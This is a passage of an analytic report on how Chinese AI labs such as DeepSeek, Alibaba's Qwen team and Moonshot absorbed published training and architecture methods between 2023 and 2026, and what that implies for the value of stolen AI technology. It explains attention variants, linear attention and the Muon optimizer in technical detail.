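# How well Chinese frontier AI labs absorb outside techniques, 2023 to 2026, and what that means for theft

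## What absorptive capacity is and why it matters for technology theft

Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise outside knowledge, make it work in its own setting and build on it. Management researchers developed the idea to explain why some firms profit from discoveries made elsewhere while others with access to the same research do not. Security scholars later borrowed it to estimate how much a country gains when it steals a rival's technology.

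That estimate now matters for artificial intelligence. Between 2023 and 2026, three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot, released AI models that came close to the best American ones, using less compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models). They may be unusually good at absorbing techniques that others invented. If so, a stolen technique may be more useful to them than sceptics of technology theft assume, and they may have less need to steal a finished model, because they can build a comparable one themselves. Alternatively, they may have trained their models on the answers of American models, in which case their models' performance would be much weaker evidence of how well they grasp the methods.

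### Where the ability comes from

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. Their main claim is that this ability depends largely on prior related knowledge. They start with individual learners. Students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP, partly because they already understood various programming concepts. A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its members' abilities, because someone has to notice an outside idea and colleagues have to know enough to take it up. Their expertise must therefore overlap without being identical.

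A firm gets most of this prior knowledge from its own research. Cohen and Levinthal treat research spending as producing both new results and the ability to use other people's. A firm's own research matters more when the outside knowledge is harder to learn, and would not matter at all if anyone could use that knowledge without special expertise. They also doubt that a firm can gain this ability quickly by hiring, since part of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and documents do not fully capture. They use the term "lockout" for what can happen when a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field. It may never get back in, because it can no longer tell which developments are important and because catching up costs more the longer it waits.

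Cohen and Levinthal conclude from the psychology of learning that the capacity to absorb knowledge and the capacity to create it are quite similar. This complicates any attempt to measure absorption, because the two are unlikely to separate cleanly and original work by a Chinese lab is not evidence against absorption.

Zahra and George (2002), in a review also titled *Absorptive Capacity*, separated the potential to use knowledge from its realised use. Easterby-Smith, Graca and colleagues set out the model's four stages. Acquiring and assimilating knowledge make up the potential, and transforming and exploiting it make up the realised use. An AI lab might acquire a technique by getting the paper, the code or a person who knows it. It would assimilate the technique once its researchers understood why it works and could reproduce it in a small experiment. It would then transform the technique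 by fitting it to its own chips, data and software, usually with changes, and exploit it by running it inside a model that people use. A company can be good at the first two stages and bad at the last two, so that it understands many techniques but doesn't get them into products.

Theft by itself helps only with acquisition. People who doubt that technology theft works expect the thief to fail at the other three stages.

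### The friction argument

According to the friction argument, stolen technical information yields little capability because the thief lacks the people, organisation and equipment to use it. Lindsay (2015), in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity*, questioned China's ability to absorb stolen data, especially at the most competitive end of the value chain, where American firms dominate. Lindsay's policy brief *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (2015) names two organisational obstacles, information overload and a compartmentalised bureaucracy. Hackers may steal petabytes, but someone must then find the useful part and get it to engineers in a different institution. Lindsay observes that China struggled to turn even legitimately obtained foreign data into competitive advantage. Lindsay and Cheung (2015), in *From Exploitation to Innovation*, trace stolen information from acquisition through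 institutional absorption to use against competitors, and argue that inefficiencies at any point can reduce its value. Pu (2015), in *Article Review 38*, highlights Lindsay's point that copying can even deepen a country's dependence on foreign technology.

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that imitation beats innovation only when entry barriers are low and know-how travels easily, and that the growing complexity of weapons has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Making such weapons now requires equipment so specialised that civilian industry cannot substitute for it. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy manufactured its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Know-how has also become tacit. When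 the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a material used in its own nuclear warheads, it failed repeatedly because few records survived and nearly all the experienced staff had left. It succeeded after ten years and more than $90 million. Know-how is also held more by organisations than by individuals. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a defector could take only a fraction of what they knew.

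Two cases carry the historical argument. Imperial Germany matched Britain's revolutionary battleship *Dreadnought* within three to five years, although its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design, and it did so partly by drawing on civilian strengths in steel and chemicals. China had far better access to foreign technology, through investment, joint ventures and cyber espionage, but twenty years after it began work on a stealth fighter Gilli and Gilli still judged the result inferior to the American F-22. On this account a thief must meet three conditions:

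- tacit knowledge, or access to the people who hold it;
- an organisation that can sort stolen material, pass it to the right engineers and integrate it with everything else;
- an industrial base with the particular laboratories, machines and skilled workers that the technology requires.

Stolen designs are still useful. Mauro Gilli granted in an interview that it is much better to have them than not (Gady, 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*). How closely a company that trains chatbots resembles a maker of fighter jets is a separate question that depends on how the company makes its product.

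### How a language model is built

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It does this with a neural network, which is many layers of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

In pretraining, the company feeds the network trillions of tokens of text and code. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the training software computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The software then nudges every weight in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats. Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb puts the total at

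$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights that take part in processing each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

$N$ counts only the weights used for each token, so designers can enlarge a model without a matching increase in arithmetic. In a mixture of experts, they divide much of the network into smaller sub-networks, called experts, and add a router that sends each token through only a few of them. If 10 billion of the 100 billion weights are active for any one token, the run takes about a tenth of the arithmetic it would take with all of them active. But the chips must still hold all 100 billion weights in memory and pass tokens between experts, and without correction the router tends to overload a few experts while the rest learn little. Much of the engineering in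 these models goes into those problems.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so companies train it further. They start with examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it towards what scores well. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. With enough training on automatically checked tasks, a model can learn to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers call such a model a reasoning model.

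The end product of a training run is a set of files containing the final weights. Anyone with those files, suitable software and enough chips can run the model. The files hold no record of the failed experiments, the choice of data or the settings that kept the run stable.

### What a thief can take

Weights are the most obvious target. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes them as the end product of all a developer's spending on compute, data and engineering, which for a leading model is hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who gets them has a working model at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025.

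An algorithmic insight is a technique or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, lists network designs, ways of cleaning data, reinforcement-learning methods and ways of running a finished model cheaply as examples. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is roughly a threefold gain each year in effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A lab short of chips has a clear reason to want such methods.

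Insights are also hard to guard. A company can lock away its weights on a few servers, but an insight may exist in code, internal documents and the memories of the people who worked on it. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that someone who stole the core method of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. They add that a stolen training recipe has value only for an actor with the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, and the friction argument depends on this condition.

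Outputs are the text that a model returns to its users. Anyone with an account can collect them without breaking in, although the developer's terms may forbid certain uses. A competitor can collect millions of answers and train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. The competitor can reproduce some of the stronger model's behaviour this way, but doesn't get the weights or an explanation of how the developer produced that behaviour.

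The categories overlap somewhat. Someone with a model's weights can work out some of the design choices behind it, and an outsider can sometimes infer a method from what a model does. For example, anyone who used a reasoning model could see the idea behind it.

### The companies

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up the Hangzhou company DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money and some of its chips. DeepSeek's best-known models are DeepSeek-V3, a general model from December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025.

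Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen family of AI models. The Qwen team has released models in many sizes since 2023 and has access to a large corporation's data centres.

Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up founded in 2023 by the researcher Yang Zhilin and others. It makes the Kimi chatbot and the Kimi models.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and develops the GLM models. It is a useful comparison because it works under similar limits on chips, and a strength it shares with the other three is less likely to be peculiar to one company.

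All four have published technical reports and released many of their models with open weights, which anyone may download. Outsiders can therefore inspect much of what they built.

### What would count as absorption

Speed is the easiest sign of absorptive capacity to observe. If a lab has a working version of a technique within months of its publication, it probably had the related knowledge already, as Cohen and Levinthal would predict. But dates can mislead, because two labs may reach the same idea independently.

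A harder test is whether the technique works at scale. Methods that help a small experimental model often do nothing for a large one, or make its training unstable, so a lab that carries a borrowed method through a full training run has done much more than read the paper. Improving on the original is harder still. The best evidence of improvement is an ablation, in which researchers train two models that differ only in the change under study and compare them at equal compute. Labs usually run their own ablations and choose which to report, so use by others is important evidence too. A competitor that builds the modified technique into its own model commits its own compute because it expects the gain to be real.

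Benchmark scores are weaker evidence than any of these, because distillation can raise a model's score even if its makers haven't mastered a new method.

A lab that passed all four tests would have done so mostly with published methods, which wouldn't show that it could do as well with stolen fragments. Researchers write papers to be understood. Papers give reasons and comparisons, often with code, and other groups soon report what went wrong when they tried the methods. Stolen material comes with none of this help. In Gady's interview, Mauro Gilli listed defects in stolen weapons information that apply easily to AI: missing details, superseded versions, instructions that look wrong to an outsider, and nothing about how the parts fit together. But companies tend to publish what they are willing to give away. A well-chosen secret could be worth more than anything in the open literature, or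 it could be a page of settings that makes sense only to the team that wrote it.

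## Published methods the labs adopted and extended

In 2023 Chinese developers mostly built language models to an American design. Meta released LLaMA, whose weights researchers could download, in February and Llama 2 in July (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*). DeepSeek's first general model and the Yi models from 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, came out in November and largely followed LLaMA's design. Like LLaMA, they used rotary position embeddings, which record a token's place in the text by rotating the lists of numbers that represent it. They also used the same method of keeping numbers in range between layers and the same non-linear function inside each layer. 01.AI credited Yi's performance mainly to its training data.

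Copying LLaMA made commercial sense because existing software could run the new models with little change. It is weak evidence of absorptive capacity, since Meta had explained the design in a paper and released code for it. Meta had also borrowed from Chinese work, adopting the rotary embeddings that Su Jianlin and colleagues at the company Zhuiyi published in 2021. Su later joined Moonshot.

By 2026 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had redesigned two expensive parts of the LLaMA recipe, the attention mechanism and the optimizer. They started from published work, much of it American, so outsiders can compare the labs' versions with the originals.

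### Storing less for each token

Attention is the step in which a language model uses information from earlier in the text. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the new token's query by the key of every earlier token to get a score, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the earlier tokens' values in those proportions. Large models run dozens of these computations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. In the original design, each head has its own queries, keys and values.

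The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so software keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them for every new token. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that this cache speeds up generation but becomes a bottleneck when the text is long. Every token adds to the cache, and a chip with a full memory can't serve more users.

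Google researchers had published two ways to shrink the cache. In multi-query attention (2019), all the heads in a layer share one key and one value. In grouped-query attention (2023), each small group of heads shares one key and one value. Both methods save memory but lose some accuracy.

DeepSeek-V2 introduced a third way in May 2024, multi-head latent attention. DeepSeek kept separate keys and values for every head but compressed them all into one short list, and stored only that. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation:

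$$c_t = W^{DKV}h_t, \qquad k_t = W^{UK}c_t, \qquad v_t = W^{UV}c_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the layer's input for token $t$, a vector of 7,168 numbers in DeepSeek-V3. The first matrix reduces it to $c_t$, which has 512 numbers. The other two matrices expand $c_t$ into keys and values for all 128 heads. Training adjusts the three matrices together with the rest of the model, so the model learns what information to keep in those 512 numbers.

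Rotary embeddings are incompatible with this scheme. The software merges the expansion matrix into the query calculation in advance so that it doesn't have to rebuild every old key for each new token, but it can't do this if each key is also rotated according to its position. DeepSeek therefore added a separate 64-number key, shared by all the heads, to carry the position. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) calls this a decoupled strategy.

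For each token, one layer of ordinary attention with DeepSeek-V3's heads would store a key and a value of 128 numbers for each of 128 heads:

$$2 \times 128 \times 128 = 32{,}768$$

Latent attention stores

$$512 + 64 = 576$$

which is about 57 times less. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so at two bytes per number it needs about 70 KB per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports the same figure, against 327 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest that DeepSeek-V3 accepts, the cache takes up about 9 GB. With ordinary attention it would take up more than 500 GB.

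The 57-fold figure somewhat overstates the design's advantage, because many large models already used grouped-query attention by 2024. With eight groups and keys of the same length, that method stores 2,048 numbers per layer, only 3.6 times as many as latent attention. The larger gain may be in quality, since DeepSeek reports that latent attention performs about as well as ordinary attention. Moonshot evidently believed this, because it used latent attention in both Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

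### Reading less of what is stored

Latent attention makes each cache entry smaller but leaves the number of comparisons unchanged. Each new token still looks at every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. OpenAI researchers proposed in 2019 that each token look at only some of the others, in a fixed pattern. In DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), the model learns which ones to look at. A small extra component, the lightning indexer, scores every earlier position $s$ for the current token $t$:

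$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{h} w_{t,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(q_{t,h}\cdot K_s\right)$$

The indexer's queries $q$ and keys $K$ take little compute. The weights $w$ set how much each indexer head counts, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The main attention step then runs only on the highest-scoring positions.

DeepSeek combined this method with heavier compression in DeepSeek-V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and accepts a million tokens of text. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) sets out, almost all of the model alternates between two kinds of attention layer:

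- Compressed sparse attention merges the cache into one entry for every 4 tokens, and the indexer picks 1,024 of these entries. For a million tokens, the layer holds 250,000 entries and reads about 0.4 percent of them.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads them all. For a million tokens, that is about 7,800 entries.

Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

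DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of text, V4 needs 27 percent of the arithmetic per new token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needed, although V4 activates more weights. Its cache is about 2 percent of the size that a common form of grouped-query attention would need. These savings follow mostly from the design, so there is little reason to doubt them.

The design's effect on quality is harder to judge. The smaller V4-Flash activates 13 billion weights per token, against V3.2's 37 billion. Before any fine-tuning, it scored higher than V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's internal tests, including MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions (68.3 against 65.5), but lower on BigCodeBench, a programming test (56.8 against 63.9). DeepSeek changed the training data, the optimizer and several other components at the same time, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the new attention layers.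 Outsiders also can't compare the design with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which are unpublished.

### Borrowed parts and repairs

DeepSeek also adopted several smaller methods and published a controlled comparison for one of them. In April 2024 researchers at Meta published multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several upcoming tokens instead of only the next one. DeepSeek-V3 used it eight months later. Meta's version made the extra predictions independently, and DeepSeek changed the method so that each prediction builds on the one before. DeepSeek trained two models of about 229 billion weights on the same 540 billion tokens, one with the method and one without. With it, the score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 44.5 to 53.7 and on the mathematics test GSM8K from 72.3 to 74.0. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 67.5 to 66.6.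 DeepSeek kept the method unchanged in V4.

Hyper-connections, a method from researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, needed more work. In a standard network, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that passes through the whole model. Hyper-connections widen this into several parallel lists that each layer mixes in learned proportions. When DeepSeek stacked many such layers, training often became numerically unstable because small amplifications compound. If each of 61 layers made the signal 10 percent larger, it would grow more than 300-fold.

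DeepSeek fixed this by allowing only mixing matrices with no negative entries, in which every row and every column adds up to one. Such a matrix can't amplify a signal, and multiplying two of them gives another of the same kind, so the guarantee holds at any depth. The software produces one by making all the entries positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The rescaling procedure is a textbook algorithm, but DeepSeek worked out what had gone wrong and found the mathematics to prevent it.

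Two other stabilising methods in V4 came from OpenAI. One lets an attention head give little weight to the whole text when nothing in it is relevant. The other caps extreme values inside the experts. OpenAI had used both in gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, and *DeepSeek-V4* credits OpenAI for them.

### Linear attention

Alibaba and Moonshot took a more radical approach to reducing the memory that long texts require, called linear attention. A linear attention layer keeps a fixed-size table of numbers, called the state, instead of a growing cache. It updates the state with each token and then discards that token's key and value. A state of 128 by 128 numbers takes up the same memory after a million tokens as after ten. But a fixed-size state can't retain everything, and early versions lost details that ordinary attention could look up.

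In December 2024 Songlin Yang of MIT and two researchers at the American chipmaker NVIDIA published Gated DeltaNet, which controls this forgetting. Its update has two steps:

$$\tilde S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \tilde S_t + \beta_t\, k_t\left(v_t - \tilde S_t^{\top}k_t\right)^{\top}$$

The layer first multiplies the whole state by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. It then looks up the new key $k_t$ in the scaled state, subtracts the result from the new value $v_t$, and writes the difference back under $k_t$ with strength $\beta_t$. If $\beta_t$ is 1 and the key has length 1, the new value replaces the old one, so looking up the same key immediately afterwards returns exactly $v_t$. Anything stored under unrelated keys is still there.

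In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team used Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers of Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion weights. The fourth used full attention so that the model could still retrieve exact details.

Moonshot changed the rule itself a month later, in Kimi Linear. Gated DeltaNet has a single fading factor for each head. Moonshot gave every row of the state its own:

$$\tilde S_t = \mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1}$$

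Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention lets an attention head keep some information for a long time while other information fades quickly. Moonshot used three of these layers for every full-attention layer, and it used DeepSeek's latent attention in the full-attention layers. Since only a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows with the context, the cache shrinks by up to 75 percent. Moonshot reported that its model generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

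Other developers' experiments support the claim about quality. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Moonshot's version in models of 5 to 15 billion weights lowered training loss by about 0.02. It also raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points and MMLU-Pro scores by 5. The developers then adopted Moonshot's version.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives a more mixed picture of speed. The paper compares many small models, each with 350 million weights and trained on 15 billion tokens. Moonshot's layers, mixed with full attention and trained with the Muon optimizer, had the lowest final loss, 2.273, against 2.349 for ordinary attention with the same optimizer. But they ran at 71 percent of the speed of the fastest design, compared with 80 percent for ordinary attention. Their speed advantage depends on long texts, because ordinary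 attention needs more computation for each new token as the text grows.

In nine months, Moonshot took its modification of an American method from an experimental model, Kimi Linear, to its flagship, Kimi K3. Kimi Linear had 48 billion weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) dates K3's announcement to 16 July 2026 and puts its size at 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice that of DeepSeek-V4. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), K3 activates 104 billion weights per token and has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of latent attention.

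Moonshot had expert help with Kimi Linear, because Songlin Yang, the first author of Gated DeltaNet, co-wrote the Kimi Linear report. Access to people who hold the tacit knowledge is one of Gilli and Gilli's conditions for successful imitation. The case is therefore weak evidence of what Moonshot could do with a stolen document alone.

### The Muon optimizer

Muon is a better test in that respect. It is an optimizer, the rule that sets how much each weight changes at each step of training. Most developers used AdamW, which treats every weight separately and tracks the average direction and size of its recent changes. In December 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan published a blog post on Muon, which treats a whole matrix of weights as one object. PyTorch, which makes the most widely used software for training neural networks, reports that Muon was 35 percent faster than AdamW in a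 public contest to train a small language model quickly. Jordan went to work at OpenAI, so Moonshot had his post and code but did not have him on staff.

Training software computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the penalty fastest, and keeps a running total of recent gradients for each matrix. Call this total $M$. Any matrix can be written as

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

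where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each direction. Usually a few singular values are large and most are small, so a step along $M$ would change the weights mainly in a few directions. Muon replaces $M$ with approximately

$$O = UV^{\top}$$

in which every singular value is one. Directions that rarely show up in the gradient then get as large a step as common ones.

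Exact decomposition would be too slow to repeat at every step. Muon instead scales the matrix down and applies a polynomial to it five times, which has this effect on each singular value $x$:

$$f(x) = 3.4445x - 4.7750x^3 + 2.0315x^5$$

A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71 in successive steps. It doesn't converge, but it ends up near one, which is close enough in practice.

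Moonshot published *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) in February 2025, about two months after Jordan's post. The paper lists three questions that Jordan had left open: whether the method would work for models with billions of weights, how to run it across many chips, and whether it would help in later stages of training as well as in pretraining.

The team found that Muon's advantage shrank as models and training runs grew. Some weights grew beyond the range in which the chips' 16-bit number format is accurate. The team added weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In a test that trained a model with 800 million weights on 100 billion tokens, plain Muon learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished ahead of both plain Muon and AdamW.

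They also found that the size of Muon's steps depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns, the typical change to a single weight is $\sqrt{1/\max(A,B)}$, so large matrices learned too slowly and small ones too fast. Multiplying by $\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$ cancels the difference, and a further factor of 0.2 brings the steps to about the size that AdamW takes. The full rule became

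$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\left(0.2\,\sqrt{\max(A,B)}\;O_t + \lambda W_{t-1}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay. A lab could now switch optimizers without searching for new settings, because those it had tuned for AdamW still worked. Moonshot was not alone in finding these fixes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others were adding weight decay and discussing the scaling problem at the same time.

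The second question was whether Muon could run efficiently on a large model, which developers split across many chips. With AdamW, each chip can update its own share of the weights independently, but Muon needs the whole weight matrix to compute an update. Moonshot wrote a version that gathers the pieces of each matrix, computes the update and keeps only the part each chip needs. It uses half as much additional memory as AdamW, and Moonshot reported no noticeable slowdown.

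The answer to the third question was mostly negative. When the team fine-tuned a Qwen model that Alibaba had already pretrained, Muon did no better than the older optimizer. The model scored 85.8 on GSM8K with Muon and 89.8 with the older optimizer.

### How large the saving is

Liu and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW by training five pairs of models with 399 million to 1.5 billion weights. They searched for the best AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, which if anything favours AdamW. Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. *Muon* (2025), an independent small-scale test, found 48 to 52 percent.

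Whether the saving holds for much larger models is less clear. Moonshot's fitted curves fall slightly more steeply for AdamW than for Muon, which, taken literally, implies that the saving shrinks as compute grows. But the difference is small, and the independent test found a slight trend the other way. No one has published a matched comparison at the size of a leading model, which would mean paying for two full training runs.

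The largest clean comparison is Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights that Moonshot built on a DeepSeek design. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonshot compared it with a twin trained with AdamW:

| Test | DeepSeek's small model (AdamW) | Moonshot's twin (AdamW) | Moonlight (Muon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 41.4 | 45.3 | 43.2 |
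| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 31.4 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.7 | 16.1 | 19.8 |

Muon helped most with programming and harder mathematics and did not improve general knowledge. The models in the first two columns have the same architecture and the same type of optimizer. DeepSeek trained on slightly more tokens, but Moonshot's AdamW model scored much higher, most likely because its training data was better. On most of these tests, the gap between these two models was larger than the gain from Muon. Labs describe their choice of data only in outline, so a lab's most valuable knowledge may be missing from its papers.

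### From Muon to MuonClip

Moonshot used Muon for Kimi K2 in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for each token. *QK Clip*, a first-hand account from Moonshot, reports a new problem the team met while developing it. Scores inside the attention layers, called logits, began to grow uncontrollably once models reached hundreds of billions of weights, which makes training unstable.

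The existing remedies didn't suit Moonshot's model. One common method caps the scores, but jianyuh (2025) notes in *Read on Kimi-K2* that the underlying products of queries and keys grow too large before the cap applies. Another method rescales each key to a standard size, which latent attention rules out because the software never builds the full keys when it generates text. Moonshot had adopted latent attention from one source and Muon from another, and combining them caused a problem that neither source had addressed.

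Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, works on the weights. After each training step, the software checks the largest score $S_{\max}$ that each head produced. If it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the software multiplies the matrices that produce that head's queries and keys by

$$\sqrt{\tau / S_{\max}}$$

With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, for example, the rule halves each matrix, which lowers the score to 100. Heads with scores below the threshold stay as they are. Moonshot calls the combination of Muon and this rule MuonClip. According to *Kimi K2*, the team trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training penalty that can force a lab to repeat part of a run.

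DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW but switched to Muon for most of V4, crediting both Jordan and Moonshot. It kept Moonshot's weight decay and scaling, though *MeqMuon* (2026) notes that it used a scaling factor of 0.18 where Moonlight and K2 used 0.2. It left out QK-Clip because V4's attention design makes it possible to rescale queries and keys directly.

DeepSeek also changed the polynomial step. V4 applies Jordan's polynomial eight times and then, twice, another one that settles at one:

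$$g(x) = 2x - 1.5x^3 + 0.5x^5$$

The value that started at 0.1 now ends at 1.00 instead of 0.71. Moonshot had tried ten steps of the original polynomial and seen no benefit, but later research suggests that precision matters more in larger models. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked singular values in models of up to 2.8 billion weights and concluded that in some late layers of a frontier-sized model, the values would become too small for the usual approximation unless developers used more steps or better coefficients.

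Kimi K3 also uses the Muon optimizer, in a variant called Per-Head Muon. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, according to PyTorch. All three competitors, which differ in size and background, trained flagship models with it, and that is stronger evidence for Muon than Moonshot's own measurements.

Some researchers think Moonshot's success depended on favourable conditions, and *Dion3* (2026) lists several. The training software available at the time happened to store data in a way that suited Muon, but later versions stopped doing so. Moonshot's model consisted mostly of small experts, so its matrices were small and took little compute to process, and its way of dividing work among chips spread Muon's extra calculation evenly. *Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) objects that clipping attention scores needs changes specific to each architecture and doesn't address instability elsewhere in the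 model.

### How fast the methods moved

| Method | Published | Chinese model that used it | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction (Meta) | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 8 |
| Gated DeltaNet (MIT and NVIDIA) | December 2024 | Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 9 |
| Muon (Keller Jordan) | December 2024 | Moonlight | February 2025 | 2 |
| Muon (Keller Jordan) | December 2024 | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 7 |
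| Stabilising methods in gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | 8 |

These intervals overstate how long the labs took to master the methods, because they include the time spent training and testing each model. They are still short enough to suggest that the labs already had most of the related knowledge. The table omits methods that labs tried and abandoned, which they seldom publish. It also does not show that the Chinese labs were faster than American ones, which rarely disclose when they adopt a technique.

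### Chinese methods in American hands

American developers now use Chinese methods too. NVIDIA's open-source training library supports both Muon and MuonClip, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) presents MuonClip as the solution to exploding attention scores in trillion-parameter models. The American start-up Arcee cites Kimi K2 and Kimi Linear in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), although that doesn't prove it used their methods.

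Researchers and product developers have also adopted the models themselves. Every entry before September 2024 in Lambert's list of open-weight models used for research came from Meta, and every entry since then is a version of Qwen. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

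Engineers elsewhere chose the Chinese labs' methods when they had alternatives, which makes it harder to dismiss the labs as imitators. Adopting a training method is better evidence of this than using a Chinese model in a product, which may reflect only the model's price and licence.

### What the papers supplied

Sceptics of technology theft can still object that the labs had help that would not come with stolen fragments. Jordan released working code for Muon, and others were discussing its faults while Moonshot was fixing them. One of the inventors of linear attention co-authored Moonshot's work on it. Even a good paper may not be enough without code. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, omits some details of its attention layers and refers readers to the released code for an unambiguous version.

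The objection is weaker for problems that the publications didn't solve. Jordan's post did not explain how to keep weights from growing in a large model, and no one had described what would happen when Muon was combined with latent attention at Kimi K2's size. DeepSeek's training became unstable when it used hyper-connections as published. In each case, engineers had to notice the fault, find its cause and test a fix on their own hardware. They would need the same skills to make an incomplete stolen technique work.

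Some of this knowledge is practical. While training V4, DeepSeek found that it could stop loss spikes by having the router use slightly older weights than the rest of the model when choosing experts. It did this only when a spike appeared. DeepSeek published the method, though it says it doesn't fully understand why the method works. If a rival kept such a trick secret, a thief could still take it in a few lines of code, but the thief's engineers would have to work out when to use it.

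## Reasoning models rebuilt without a published recipe

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Labs that wanted to build their own had a blog post with two graphs and some sample outputs, whereas Moonshot had Keller Jordan's post and working code when it adopted Muon. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek and Moonshot both released models that matched o1 on mathematics. Of the public cases, this one most resembles a lab working from a stolen fragment.

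### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives the central idea in one sentence: large-scale reinforcement learning teaches the model to make good use of its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Two graphs show the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute the model uses to think about each question. The compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute.

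OpenAI also wrote in the post that the model learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change its approach when the first one fails. The company published o1-preview's reasoning on several difficult problems, so competitors could see what a successful chain of thought looked like.

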